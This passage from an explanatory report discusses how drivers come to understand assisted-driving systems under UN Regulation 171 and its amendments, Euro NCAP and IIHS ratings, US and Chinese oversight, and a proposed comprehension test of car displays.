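This material must not "mislead the customer about the capabilities and limits of the system" or its level of automation. The introduction also advises manufacturers not to use terms in advertising that national authorities have judged misleading.

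No one is required to check that drivers have read the materials, and according to the introduction, neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand them. The introduction mentions two possible remedies. One is to educate drivers and reassess them, but this would place duties on drivers, which the regulation isn't intended to do. The other is a common standard for displays, messages and ways of overriding the system, so that people who change cars don't have to relearn them.

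### Amendments that allow the car to do more

The 2024 text of UN R171 did not allow hands-free driving. Countries have since adopted a first series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), this series provides for systems that start manoeuvres themselves or skip requests to hold the wheel. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a second series, which was due for a final vote that June. It is unclear whether it passed.

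The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, opposes the second series. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), ETSC explains that a car could overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could have their hands off the wheel during this manoeuvre on motorways, but not on other roads. The main safeguard would be a check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC objects that this check doesn't show whether the driver is ready to act, and that the rules make it harder to tell assistance from automation.

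Some governments had doubts too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* quotes the record of the January meeting, where China's representative asked for evidence that earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before amending them. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems, but gave no evidence about the cars already on the road.

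Another proposal is due for a vote in November 2026. As first drafted, it would let systems operate without asking drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The working party amended the draft before adopting it. France's expert had argued that the concept of a highway-like road belonged only in the second series.

These changes make drivers' understanding more important. A car that overtakes by itself looks more like one that needs no supervision, and UNECE warns in its introduction that drivers supervise less as systems get better. One useful provision in the original text was to inform the driver of such manoeuvres at least three seconds beforehand where possible. That is about as long as people needed to act on a cue in the coin-collecting game described earlier.

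### How Euro NCAP awards its points

Euro NCAP can reward designs that go beyond the legal minimum, although carmakers don't need its rating to sell a car. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives up to 100 points each for Driver Engagement, Vehicle Assistance and Safety Backup. Safety Backup covers sensor failures, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance.

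The final score is out of 200, because only the lower of the first two scores counts:

total = the lower of (Driver Engagement, Vehicle Assistance) + Safety Backup

Better steering and braking raise a car's rating only if the car also keeps the driver sufficiently involved. A total score of 160 earns the top grade, "Very Good".

Suppose a car has a modestly named system with accurate advertising and a clear handbook. The scores below are invented but follow the protocol's rules.

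| Driver Engagement | Maximum | This car | Why it loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for buyers | 25 | 23 | The quick-start guide works on a phone but not on the car's screen |
| Status display | 25 | 22.5 | There is no sound or vibration when assistance drops |
| Driver monitoring | 25 | 16 | The car doesn't detect phone use, and senses hands only through force on the wheel |
| Shared steering | 25 | 23 | The wheel is harder to turn with the system on |
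| Total | 100 | 84.5 | |

If the car scores 88 for Vehicle Assistance and 84 for Safety Backup, its total is 84.5 + 84 = 168.5, and it is rated "Very Good". It loses only 2.5 points because its steering support cuts out silently.

The handbook and the quick-start guide, the two items that have to explain the system's limits, contribute 8 points to this score. Without them the total would be 160.5, so the car could still get the top grade with no explanation of those limits, though in Europe Regulation 171 would separately require one. The system's name is worth up to 10 points, the same maximum as the handbook and guide combined.

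None of the 100 Driver Engagement points depends on asking drivers what they believe. An assessor reads the handbook, checks that the status display is always visible near the driver's line of sight, and measures the force needed to steer around an imaginary pothole. The preference for green symbols may help drivers who change cars, because colours vary so much between brands, but the assessor doesn't check whether drivers know what green means. Manufacturers can submit evidence, possibly including driver studies, that additional strategies keep drivers engaged, but this evidence need not show that drivers understand the features.

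The protocol is stronger on attention. It gives points to cars that detect when drivers repeatedly glance away for short periods, as the San Antonio driver did, or use a phone, which probably contributed to the Philadelphia crash. It also gives points for locking the driver out of assisted driving after about three distractions within half an hour. Regulation 171 requires a lock-out only for prolonged inattention, at the latest when the car begins a second automatic safe stop.

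The detection criteria come from a companion protocol, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026), which also covers the design of ordinary controls. This protocol is part of the main star rating, which is separate from the assisted-driving grade. The only link between them is that a car with assisted driving must earn at least half the points for both monitoring and shared steering before it can score for driver monitoring in its star rating.

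In the United States, the IIHS safeguards ratings have a similar emphasis. Like Euro NCAP, IIHS favours lane centring that stays on when the driver steers. The NTSB cites both organisations' driver-monitoring tests as more stringent than any US government requirement. The IIHS ratings concern the safeguards built into the car. Good safeguards can protect a driver who misunderstands the system, so a good rating is not evidence that drivers understand it.

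### The United States and China

No federal standard in the United States sets performance requirements for Level 2 systems. After investigating the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found "insufficient federal oversight" and a lack of federal guidelines for designing such systems, and it has recommended guidelines and monitoring requirements. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement under which UNECE made Regulation 171, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

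The American system is stronger than the EU's after a car goes on sale. Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls. ETSC points out that the EU has no central agency with this role. More modestly, UNECE has adopted guidance for approval authorities on sharing incident information through a common database. Crash reports could reveal that drivers misunderstand a display, but only if investigators ask what the driver believed.

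China has more reason than most countries to regulate these systems. In 2026, 70% of new passenger cars sold there had combined driver assistance, according to industry ministry figures cited in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026). China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country was developing its own standard corresponding to Regulation 171. It is unclear how far that standard has progressed since then, or whether it will require users to take training or pass a test.

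A separate Chinese draft standard, for automated driving systems, was awaiting approval in June 2026. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that it strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and excessive trust. This comes closer to helping drivers understand the features than a rule about icons does, but training can mean anything from a compulsory lesson to a video that drivers can skip.

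UNECE adopted international rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to Mondaq, they cover only Level 3 and above, and require manufacturers to deal with foreseeable misuse and risks in how people interact with the system.

### Testing what drivers believe

Economist Enterprise surveyed more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, with funding from the Italian brake maker Brembo. The Straits Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* reports that 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do.

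The survey measured professional opinion, not drivers' knowledge or crashes. It also grouped misunderstanding with misuse, which can be deliberate. Brembo has a commercial interest in car safety. In a separate poll of more than 5,000 road users, 88% supported tougher road-safety measures, but this does not show that they support a test of displays.

No one seems to have formally proposed making such a test a condition of approval. UNECE's suggestion of reassessing drivers comes closest, but it would test the driver, not the design. In a comprehension test of the interface, people who have never used the system would learn about it as a buyer would, then say what the car will do in a set of scenes. For the resurfaced bend, they might be shown the display just after the icon turns grey and asked who is steering.

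One likely objection is that the result would depend on who took part. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and 40 people answer the question about the bend. A display that 75% of all drivers would understand has a 30% chance of passing, and one that 85% would understand has a 14% chance of failing. With 400 people, both chances fall to about 1% or less. A small test would not be enough, because a manufacturer could fairly complain if the same display could pass with one group of drivers and fail with another.

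Tests that use pictures can include many people without being expensive. The Delft survey of instrument-panel pictures reached more than 1,000 people. A simulator test would show more about behaviour but cost far more per person, so there is reason to reserve it for the most dangerous limits. Testers could also show every group the same reference display and compare the new display with it, which would reduce the effect of recruiting an unusually knowledgeable group.

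Another objection is that manufacturers would use tutorials to drill buyers in the answers if the questions were public. Changing the questions every year would make this harder, but it would also make the results hard to compare. Drawing questions at random from a large public bank would largely solve both problems. A manufacturer that taught buyers the answers to several hundred questions about the features' real limits would achieve most of the test's purpose.

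The timing of the test would also affect the result. A test taken straight after the tutorial would miss the overconfidence that Singer and Jenness found after one smooth drive. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. Authorities could add a short survey of owners after six months, with the same questions for every brand, and publish the results. The survey would cost little and would measure what drivers believe after their experience with the car may have misled them.
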